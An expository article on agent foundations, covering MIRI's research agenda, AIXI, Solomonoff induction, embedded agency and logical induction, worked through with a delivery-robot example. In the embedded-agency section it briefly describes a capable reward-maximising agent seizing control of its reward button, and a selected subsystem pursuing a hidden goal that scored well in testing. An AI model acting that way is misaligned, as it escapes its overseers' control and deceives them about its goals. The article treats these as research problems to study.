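# Agent foundations: the theory of rational agency and learning, and how it differs from cooperative AI

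## What agent foundations studies, and a first distinction from cooperative AI

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of rational agents, which are systems that form beliefs about the world and act on them to pursue goals. Researchers look for exact definitions and theorems about how such agents should learn and choose, and when they could safely trust changed versions of themselves. The field is small, and most people in it joined because they worry that advanced AI could end or cripple human civilisation. Cooperative AI, a neighbouring field, studies how AI systems that serve different people or organisations can reach good joint outcomes and avoid conflict or harmful collusion. The two fields share some researchers and a good deal of mathematics, so they are harder to separate than their names suggest.

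### An agent in an environment

The basic model has two parts, an agent and an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation, the agent responds with an action that changes the environment, and the cycle repeats. The agent has beliefs, which are probabilities for the different ways the world might be, and a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It also has a policy, a rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. "Belief" and "prefer" are technical terms here, so a simple program can have beliefs without anything resembling a human mind.

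Take a delivery robot with two routes to a customer. The short route crosses a bridge that is sometimes closed. Crossing the open bridge has utility 10, running into a closed bridge and doubling back has utility 2, and the long way round has utility 7 in any case. The robot's prior (the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence) puts the chance of a closed bridge at 30%. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

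EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The expected utility of the bridge is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and that of the long way is 7. In this model, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, so the robot heads for the bridge. Doubling all the utilities would not change the choice, because only their relative sizes matter.

On the way the robot passes a warning light. The light is unreliable. It is on during 80% of closures, but also 20% of the time when the bridge is open. Tonight it is on. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a closure:

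P(closed | light on) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The top of the fraction is the probability that the bridge is closed and the light is on, and the bottom is the probability that the light is on for any reason. With a 63% chance of closure, the expected utility of the bridge falls to about 5, so the robot should go the long way. If the light had been off, the chance of closure would have dropped to about 10%, and the bridge would have been the better choice by a wide margin. The best policy is therefore to follow the light, which has an expected utility of 8.38 before the robot sees the light, compared with 7.6 for always trying the bridge.

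The robot in this example has a ready-made list of actions, all the time it needs for the arithmetic, and just two hypotheses, one of which is certainly true. Much of agent foundations is the study of what a rational agent should do without these advantages.

### Two agents

The robot's decision doesn't affect whether the bridge is open. If the environment contains a second agent with its own goals, the best action for each agent may depend on what the other does. Game theory studies such situations mathematically. Its best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

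| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets one more point by defecting whatever B does, and since the game is symmetric, the same holds for B.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who switches from it to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 3 to 4 by defecting, and when only one player defects, the other can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, at 3 each, to the equilibrium, at 1 each. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, because the definition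 only rules out gains that a single player could make alone.

### Where the name came from

The name "agent foundations" goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a programme of open mathematical problems that two MIRI researchers, Soares and Fallenstein, had set out under a different title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The first group of problems, headed "highly reliable agent designs", concerned how to build a system that dependably pursues its goals, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Two other parts of the agenda dealt with making such a system tolerate its programmers' mistakes and with teaching it what to value. Other writers later used the first heading, often shortened to HRAD, for MIRI's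 approach in general, although it covered only one part of the agenda.

That part covers four topics, each of which drops an assumption that held for the delivery robot. "Realistic world-models" addresses the fact that a real machine is part of the world it has to learn about, whereas the robot stood outside its two-hypothesis model. "Decision theory" addresses what it means to ask what would happen if the robot took the other route, which is surprisingly hard to say for a deterministic program that will in fact take only one. "Logical uncertainty" arises because the robot's calculations took no time, but a real reasoner can know exactly how a mechanism works and still not know what it will do, because working it out takes too long. "Vingean reflection", named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a smarter successor whose actions can't all be computed in advance, and the robot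 never had to decide whether to build one.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the later title of their 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to explain why they start with theory, even though nobody at the time knew what a superhuman AI would look like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by treating the game as a tree of possible moves and working backwards from the ends of the branches. No computer can search the whole tree, but the tree defines precisely what a practical chess program approximates. Without that definition, it would be hard to explain why a shortcut deserves trust. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to develop a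 similar theory for general intelligence.

The chess analogy shows well what a foundation would be. It is weaker evidence that one exists, because chess has fixed rules and a definite end, and because, as Soares and Fallenstein concede, application has in many cases come before theory. They argue, however, that certain theoretical insights need to come first where mistakes could be catastrophic.

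They also limited the agenda to problems that people could make progress on right away, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular (getting a powerful AI system to pursue beneficial goals), and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems themselves. They left out program verification (mathematically checking software), even though they thought it crucial, because an active community was already working on it. So the original agenda lists neglected problems and doesn't cover everything one might want to know about agents.

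MIRI adopted the new title in July 2016, when it was about to start a second line of research and needed to distinguish the two. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI presented this second agenda, on machine learning, and said it would spend about half its time on each. The machine-learning agenda included questions such as how to train a system to detect when its training data do not settle how it should classify a new case, and how to make a system pursue a goal with few side effects. MIRI expected this work to help most if advanced AI came fairly soon and developed fairly directly from the machine learning of the time. The agent foundations agenda relied on fewer assumptions about when advanced AI would come or how people would build it.

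The two agendas overlapped in subject matter and differed mainly in approach. For example, both dealt with an agent's model of the world. Under agent foundations, MIRI mostly worked on formal models of systems that have no clear boundary with their environment. Under the machine-learning agenda, it planned to look for world-models in which one can state a goal about the environment itself, so that a system has no reason to tamper with its sensors.

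Since then the name has come to cover much more than MIRI's list. Three participants in an online dialogue, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, use it for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They mean something broader than the "old-school" MIRI kind, which has its roots in decision theory and logic. They wonder whether the broader sense needs its own name, such as "agent mechanics", but it doesn't have one yet. Iliad's *Announcing*, a call for applications to a conference planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the subject as "fundamental, mathematical research into agency". The topics it lists include decision theory and logical induction, which continue the 2014 agenda directly, as well as causality, learning theory and bounded optimality, the study of the best behaviour that limited computing power allows.

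How much the broad sense covers is debatable. One commenter on the dialogue compares the field with climate science. Most climate scientists may want to limit climate change, but their daily work is studying the climate. Similarly, this commenter would count "how stable are an agent's goals?" as agent foundations and leave "what are humans' goals?" to another field. The 2014 agenda drew the boundary differently, since it included a section on teaching a machine what to value. On this commenter's account, then, the broad sense covers a narrower range of questions than the agenda did, even though it allows a wider range of methods.

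### Ideal agents and real ones

Agent foundations studies two kinds of question. Normative questions are about how an ideal agent ought to reason and act, such as whether the robot should turn back when it sees the light. Descriptive questions are about which real systems are agents and how they behave, such as whether an engineer given only the robot's wiring diagram could find anything in it that amounts to a 63% belief that the bridge is closed.

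mattmacdermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, sees the two as increasingly separate bodies of work. The normative branch includes decision theory and logical induction, a method for putting probabilities on mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. At its most ambitious, the descriptive branch would take a description with no mention of agents in it, such as the weights of a neural network or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and read off the system's goals and its picture of the world, if it has any. Chess is again a useful comparison. Designing a perfect chess program, mattmacdermott points out, is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, which one could attempt without even knowing the rules.

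*Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* explains that the two branches also look for different kinds of theorem. Designing an agent takes only one example of a design that has all the desired properties. Those properties should be as strong as possible, even if almost nothing in nature has them. Describing existing agents takes a result about every member of a class, showing that any system with certain properties must have a particular structure. In this case the properties have to be weak enough for real systems to meet. Logical induction was a large advance in designing agents, but it does little to describe existing ones, since bacteria and cats probably do not contain logical inductors.

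The distinction between descriptive and normative theories matters when judging a result in the field. The objection that no real system works like that is serious for a descriptive theory but weaker for a normative one, though it still raises the question of what the ideal is for. The two branches overlap, since both have to deal with agents that have no sharp boundary with their surroundings. Some descriptive work also questions whether agency is a property to be discovered. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats calling something an agent as a modelling choice, justified by how well it compresses and predicts behaviour.

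### Counting humans and AI systems

The simplest way to tell agent foundations from cooperative AI is to count the humans and AI systems involved. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) does this for ten research areas as part of a longer assessment of their usefulness. Andrew Critch, who had co-written MIRI's machine-learning agenda with three others, defines agent foundations as the study of fundamental definitions and theorems about agency, which is close to the broad sense of the term. He then gives each area a two-term label for the number of humans and the number of AI systems in the simplest situation to which it applies.

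| Humans / AI systems | Areas on Critch's list |
|---|---|
| zero / single | agent foundations; robustness to changed conditions |
| zero / multi | multi-agent reinforcement learning |
| single / single | preference learning; human–robot interaction; side-effect minimisation; interpretability |
| single / multi | none |
| multi / single | fairness in machine learning; computational social choice |
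| multi / multi | accountability in machine learning |

Critch's label uses the word "simplest" to mean that the questions of agent foundations already arise with one AI system and nobody else present, as they did for the robot at the bridge. He does not claim that the field is only about solitary machines. By contrast, the Prisoner's Dilemma and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train several agents to interact with one another, both require at least two agents.

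Cooperative AI has no row. The nearest is multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the projects Critch thinks could help most get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive setting, which is effectively cooperative AI. But "zero humans" fits cooperative AI poorly, because the field is concerned with AI systems that act for different people. Counted strictly, much of it would belong under several humans and several machines.

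The count is a first approximation, and it has exceptions on the agent-foundations side too. Critch includes papers on disarmament games and on game theory with partly transparent players among his examples of good work in agent foundations, and *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, the call for the previous year's conference, lists "game theory and multi-agent systems" as a topic. Soares and Fallenstein had already written, in a footnote to their section on decision theory, that the procedure they sought would have to cover game theory as well, because it must find the best action even where nothing clearly separates the agent from its environment.

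## The ideal learning agent, and what changes when the agent is part of its world

The delivery robot could reason sensibly about the bridge because somebody had already given it two hypotheses and a probability for each. An agent in an unfamiliar world starts with neither. One ambitious solution is to have it consider every pattern that a computer program could generate and give simpler patterns more weight. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards and named the resulting agent AIXI. No computer can run either, but together they are the field's closest equivalent to Shannon's game tree, because they define exactly what practical learners might be approximating.

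### Predicting with every program

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose it runs a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of 5 bits then comes up with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 2^(−5), and each further bit halves the probability. Solomonoff's probability for a series of observations x is the chance that such a random program prints x:

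ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p for which T(p) begins with x

Here T is the universal machine, T(p) is what it prints when it runs program p, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict the next observation, one compares the value of ξ for each way the series could continue.

In a simplified example, the robot records every night whether the bridge is open, and only three programs exist, with invented lengths. One program copies its remaining random bits to the output, so it represents the hypothesis that the bridge opens and closes by pure chance. It needs one more random bit each night, so its weight halves every night, whether the bridge is open or closed.

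| Program | Length | Weight at the start | After open, open | After open, open, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always open | 3 bits | 16/128 | 16/128 | 0 |
| copy random bits | 4 bits | 8/128 | 2/128 | 1/128 |
| open, open, closed, repeat | 5 bits | 4/128 | 4/128 | 4/128 |

After two open nights the weights add up to 22/128. "Always open" contributes 16/128 to the prediction that the bridge will be open again, and the copying program contributes half of its 2/128, so the probability is 17/22, or about 77%. On the third night the bridge is closed. This rules out "always open" and leaves the repeating pattern favoured over the copying program by 4 to 1. The probability that the bridge will be open on the fourth night is now (4 + 0.5)/5, or 90%. If the pattern holds for three more nights, the odds in its favour grow to 32 to 1.

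If the pattern is real, there can be at most five nights on which the robot gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, however long the record gets. This is because the repeating program has weight 2^(−5), so the value of ξ for the record never falls below 2^(−5), while ξ starts at 1 or less and at least halves on each such night. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the general result that, for any yes-or-no sequence a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it. The choice of universal machine hardly matters, since any such machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length.

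However, nobody can compute ξ exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can tell a slow program from one that will run forever. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate toward the true value, but we can't know how far it still has to rise.

### Planning with the same weights

AIXI uses these weights to choose actions. In the form that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give, apart from small changes of notation, its action at step k is:

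aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step whose reward counts. Each program q is now a possible environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right. It multiplies the total future reward by the weight of the programs that would produce it. Each Σ then sums over the observations and rewards the environment might produce at that step, and each max picks the agent's best action given everything it will have seen by then. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

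Because the formula looks ahead in this way, AIXI will sometimes accept a lower expected reward now to learn something useful. Suppose the robot's utilities from the first section are nightly rewards: 10 for crossing the open bridge, 2 for finding it closed, and 7 for the long way. The robot sees the bridge only by driving there, and it considers two programs, "permanently closed" with 2 bits and "permanently open" with 3. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the robot assigns probability 1/3 to the bridge being open. On a single night, trying the bridge yields about 4.7 on average, compared with 7 for the long way. But once the robot has tried the bridge, it knows which program is right, so beforehand it can expect an average of 8 for each later night. Over three nights, trying the bridge first yields 20.7 on average, compared with 21 for always going the long way. Over four nights, it yields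 28.7 compared with 28, so AIXI tries the bridge.

Researchers still use AIXI as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence that extends well past the human level. The report is mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, including Hutter.

### A prior the agent never unlearns

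Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to AIXI only in part. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of the actions it avoids. The last example shows the problem if we add a third program, 1 bit long. Under this program, the robot gets the usual reward of 7 for going the long way, but if it ever drives onto the bridge, it gets 0 that night and every night afterwards. The three weights are now 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the new program has a probability of 4/7. If the robot tries the bridge, it can expect only about 3.4 per night from then on, so it never does, no matter how many nights it has. As long as it goes the long way, all three programs predict the same thing, so nothing it sees can change their probabilities.

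Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to AIXI, even though AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment. For any computable policy, one can choose a universal machine that gives AIXI a "dogmatic prior", under which it follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. If the policy gets only every third bit right in a guessing game, AIXI will too, and so do worse than guessing by coin flip. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ, so the result does not depend on including it.

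The theorem undermines a well-known measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter defined as the reward a policy earns across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score by definition if it uses the same prior as the measure, but with a dogmatic prior it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. There is also a universal prior under which a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, because for each one there are environments that reward it and punish the others.

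No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would justify dismissing these priors as perverse, although Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural. One could require that the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator, but one would still have to choose the reference machine. The requirement might also fail to exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when the reward threshold is 1/128. The choice of machine is crucial for an agent because the agent's beliefs affect which observations it gets. It is nearly harmless for a predictor, which receives the next observation regardless of what it believed.

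One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. A variant called BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Realizability

The guarantee for Solomonoff induction assumed that some program generates what the agent sees. This is a case of realizability, the assumption that the agent gives the true environment a probability above zero. Solomonoff induction satisfies realizability in every computable world because it includes every program, but no method that a computer can run satisfies it in all of them.

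To see why, suppose the bridge has a keeper with a copy of the robot's program. Every evening the keeper runs it to see what the robot will predict. If the robot gives an open bridge a probability above 1/2, the keeper closes it, and otherwise the keeper opens it. The keeper's routine is a simple program, so this world is computable. Yet every night the robot gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less. If the true world were among the robot's hypotheses with weight 2^(−ℓ), that could happen at most ℓ times. So the true world isn't among them, and the same argument applies to any computable prior.

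Demski and Garrabrant give a reason that doesn't depend on a contrived opponent like the keeper. A model that captures the world in every detail has to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. An agent can't store a complete copy of itself and still have room for everything else. They accept that an agent smaller than the world could know a short description of it, such as the laws of physics and a starting state. But the agent would still have logical uncertainty about most of the consequences, which standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow for.

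*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI isn't computable, so a world containing AIXI isn't among the environments AIXI considers. In game theory, where the world contains other learners, the condition that an agent's hypotheses include the true environment is called a grain of truth.

Without realizability, a Bayesian agent's predictions will still be almost as good as those of its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may never settle. Suppose the bridge is open on a random half of nights, and the robot has two hypotheses, that the probability of it being open is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Every open night doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and every closed night halves them. In the long run the odds swing arbitrarily far in both directions, so the robot will be almost certain of one wrong hypothesis and later almost certain of the other. The guarantees are weaker for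 actions. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing results that show AIXI acting well all assume realizability.

### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, see realizability as one symptom of a more general fault in the standard picture, which they illustrate with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his mind, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and improve herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Any physical robot is in Emmy's position. Water in its circuits could change what it does next, and AIXI's formula cannot represent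 that, because in the formula the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy faces problems that Alexei doesn't have at all, so even a perfect approximation to Alexei's methods would leave those problems unsolved. Their criticism of AIXI is not that it is impossible to run. They group the problems into four overlapping areas, largely reorganising Soares and Fallenstein's agenda.

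Decision theory is the problem of saying what it means to choose. Suppose Emmy can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Alexei would compare the results of two button presses. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and if she understands herself well enough, she may already know that she will take the $10. The probability that she takes the $5 is then zero, and the usual formula for what would follow if she took it requires dividing zero by zero. An agent can also take the $5 by mistake. In logic, any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. An agent that takes the $5 can therefore correctly conclude that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and can take the $5 because of that conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant describe a short program that searches for proofs about its own actions and does this if it searches for long enough.

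An embedded world-model has to fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, so it has to describe the world in terms of large-scale objects. A delivery robot's model might contain streets and parcels, and its goal might be to get parcels to the right doors. If the robot later adopts a more accurate model made up of particles, nothing in the new model is labelled "parcel", and the robot needs some way to restate its goal in the new terms. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem an ontological crisis. Humans seem to cope with it, since they didn't stop caring about their friends when they learned about atoms, but there is no general account of how.

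An agent that can build a more capable successor, or turn itself into one, has to make sure that the successor uses its abilities for the original purpose. This is called the problem of robust delegation, and the programmers of an AI system face it too. Suppose they reward an AIXI-like agent by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. If the agent is capable enough, it will get the most reward by taking control of the button, which is known as wireheading. An agent can avoid this if it instead judges the predicted results of each plan by its present utility function, because a plan to tamper with that function would then score badly. The programmers still have to specify the function. If it scores outcomes by how well they satisfy human preferences, the agent might favour giving people a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug.

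Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within a single agent. A system that builds houses might set up a subsystem to handle the stairs. If the subsystem's only goal is good stairs, it may sacrifice the rest of the house to improve them. If its goal is to build a good house, it faces the same problem as the whole system, and nothing has been simplified. Conflict can also arise by accident, when a system searches a huge number of possible programs for one that does well on a test. The program it selects may pursue a different goal that happened to produce good scores during the test.

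### Relaxing AIXI's assumptions

Some researchers prefer to modify AIXI and find its limits. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists versions for agents that modify themselves, duplicate themselves or run as part of the universe's computation. More recent work examines AIXI's assumptions one at a time.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward signal with any continuous utility function of the agent's whole history, partly because a reward maximiser arguably has reason to seize power from whoever hands out the rewards. The agent must then assign a value to histories that break off, because the mixture includes programs that print a few observations and stop, and no algorithm can remove them all. The usual interpretation is that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the program may instead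 make no prediction about what comes next, in which case the agent could assume the worst that might follow.

Whether an ending means death or ignorance can affect what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action is equally likely to give 2 or end the history. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2^t. If an ending means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the missing rewards count as 1, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. The two interpretations agree whenever the lowest possible reward is 0. Treating an ending as ignorance also makes the agent's values easier to approximate, but Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

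A second paper by the same pair, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests the simplest way of putting AIXI inside its world. Ordinary AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside. "Joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's method to the entire record of actions and observations, as if the same laws produced both. It therefore favours programs that predict its own actions well, even if they predict the environment less well. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in a world that just repeats the agent's last action back to it, there is an infinite sequence of actions for which joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. No program can generate that sequence, though, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. A standard rescaling of the probabilities, which compensates for programs that stop, guarantees learning in every deterministic computable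 environment.

Other variants let the agent consider worlds that contain something like itself. Reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers devised in 2015, does this with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the device answers at random. This works because the agent and its environment are then equally hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

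Self-AIXI (2023) is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as about the world. It weighs possible policies by how well they have predicted its past actions (*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, 2025). It plans only one step ahead and relies on its forecast of what it will do after that. People arguably plan in a similar way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025). Because an optimal policy has to be among those it considers, Self-AIXI also needs a form of realizability, which the same device can supply.

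The agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), called AIQI, uses no model of the world. It considers every available way of predicting how much reward will follow an action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally picks one at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable value, provided that its hypotheses include a correct predictor of the rewards its own behaviour will bring. AIXI has no such guarantee, because no deterministic policy can have one. The same techniques give a similar result for Self-AIXI without the special assumptions of the earlier proof. However, the best achievable value is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that ruined its prospects with an early experiment and then made the most of what was left would still meet this standard. Leike and Hutter raised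 the same objection in 2015 to a weaker standard of this type.

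## Logical induction: beliefs about facts not yet computed

AIXI has no logical uncertainty, because by definition it knows everything its hypotheses imply, as if it had already run every program. A real machine has limited computing time, so it needs a way to reason about facts it hasn't computed yet, and the usual laws of probability don't provide one.

### The trouble with an unknown digit

Someone who hasn't looked up the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. But under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from ordinary arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the claim a probability of 0, so 10% violates the laws of probability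 in either case.

The example comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which uses it to distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. The delivery robot can't learn just by thinking harder whether the bridge is closed, but anyone with a computer and enough time can calculate the digit without observing anything new.

The underlying assumption is called logical omniscience. It also appears in the standard logic of knowledge, where, as Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, agents know every tautology and every logical consequence of what they know. One possible repair is to apply the rule about A and B only after someone has proved that A implies B. But the rule then constrains beliefs too little before the proof. A reasoner could be 95% sure that each distant digit of π is a 7, and give up that belief only when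 someone computed the digit.

A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too much to require of a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues, then all at MIRI, therefore consider only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably fast, and require only that no such bookmaker can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one.

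### A market in mathematical sentences

In logical induction, the reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market. For every sentence φ, there is a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day, so a price of 10 cents means 10%. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at these prices.

A deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of theorems, much as mathematicians might add checked proofs to a database. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

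A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can change these amounts only slightly. The trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.

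To judge a trader, one looks at every world that is still plausible. A world labels each sentence true or false, and it is plausible if the labels agree with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader's net worth in a world W is

net worth = Σ shares × (W(φ) − price), summed over all its trades so far

Here W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise, and a sale counts as a negative number of shares. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

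Suppose a market treats "is this digit a 7?" as an even bet for each of the early digits of π, and always charges 50 cents a share. Suppose also that deduction takes a day to settle each digit. A trader sells one share, waits for the answer, and then sells a share on the next digit.

| Digit of π | Net worth after the sale if it is a 7 | Net worth if it is not | Actual digit | Net worth once settled |
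|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | −$0.50 | $0.50 | 9 | $0.50 |
| 13th | $0.00 | $1.00 | 7 | $0.00 |
| 14th | −$0.50 | $0.50 | 9 | $0.50 |
| 15th | $0.00 | $1.00 | 3 | $1.00 |

The trader loses on the 13th digit. But as far as anyone can tell, only about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s, so the trader gains 40 cents per sale on average and its net worth grows without limit. The market is therefore not a logical inductor. To be one, it would have to bring its prices for these sentences close to 10 cents.

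The trader has to wait for earlier sales to settle before making many more. If each digit took much longer to settle than the one before and the trader still sold a share every day, unsettled shares would pile up. In the worst plausible world, all the unsettled digits would be 7s, so the trader's net worth would have no lower bound.

Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is provable alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A market that kept offering those prices would be exploitable, so a market can fail the criterion because its prices are inconsistent with each other, as well as because they turn out wrong.

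### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing one. The central step is to find prices at which a given trader cannot profit, even though the trader's order depends on those prices.

The sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" shows the difficulty. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise the sentence is false and the share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. The continuity requirement excludes such a trader, because a continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

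With many sentences the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Each point in this cube is a list of prices between 0 and 1, and the map is:

new price of φ = old price of φ + shares of φ the trader would buy, cut off at 0 and 1

Adding a price to a number of shares is odd, but it works because the trader can't profit at any price the map leaves unchanged. At such a price, the trader either places no order for that sentence, buys at $1, or sells at $0. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these unchanged prices that the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so its total gain never reaches $1.

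The prices also have to withstand every efficient trader, so the algorithm merges all these traders into one. It lists all programs with a polynomial time limit and adds the kth on day k. It runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget, scaling down any order that could lose more than the trader has left, and sums the orders, with weights that shrink as k and the budget grow. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too. Because the algorithm sets prices that the merged trader cannot exploit, no efficient trader can exploit them.

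A market with two traders of equal weight shows how budgets affect a price. At a price of p dollars, trader A sells 10 × (p − 0.1) shares, as if the chance of a 7 were 10%, and trader B buys 10 × (0.5 − p) shares, as if the chance were 50%. Trader A has plenty of money, while trader B has $1.50. The fixed point is the price at which their orders cancel.

| Digit of π | Price | Shares B buys from A | Actual digit | B's money afterwards |
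|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14th | 30 cents | 2 | 9 | $0.90 |
| 15th | 30 cents | 2 | 3 | $0.30 |
| 16th | 23 cents | 1.3 | 2 | $0.00 |
| 17th | 10 cents | 0 | 3 | $0.00 |

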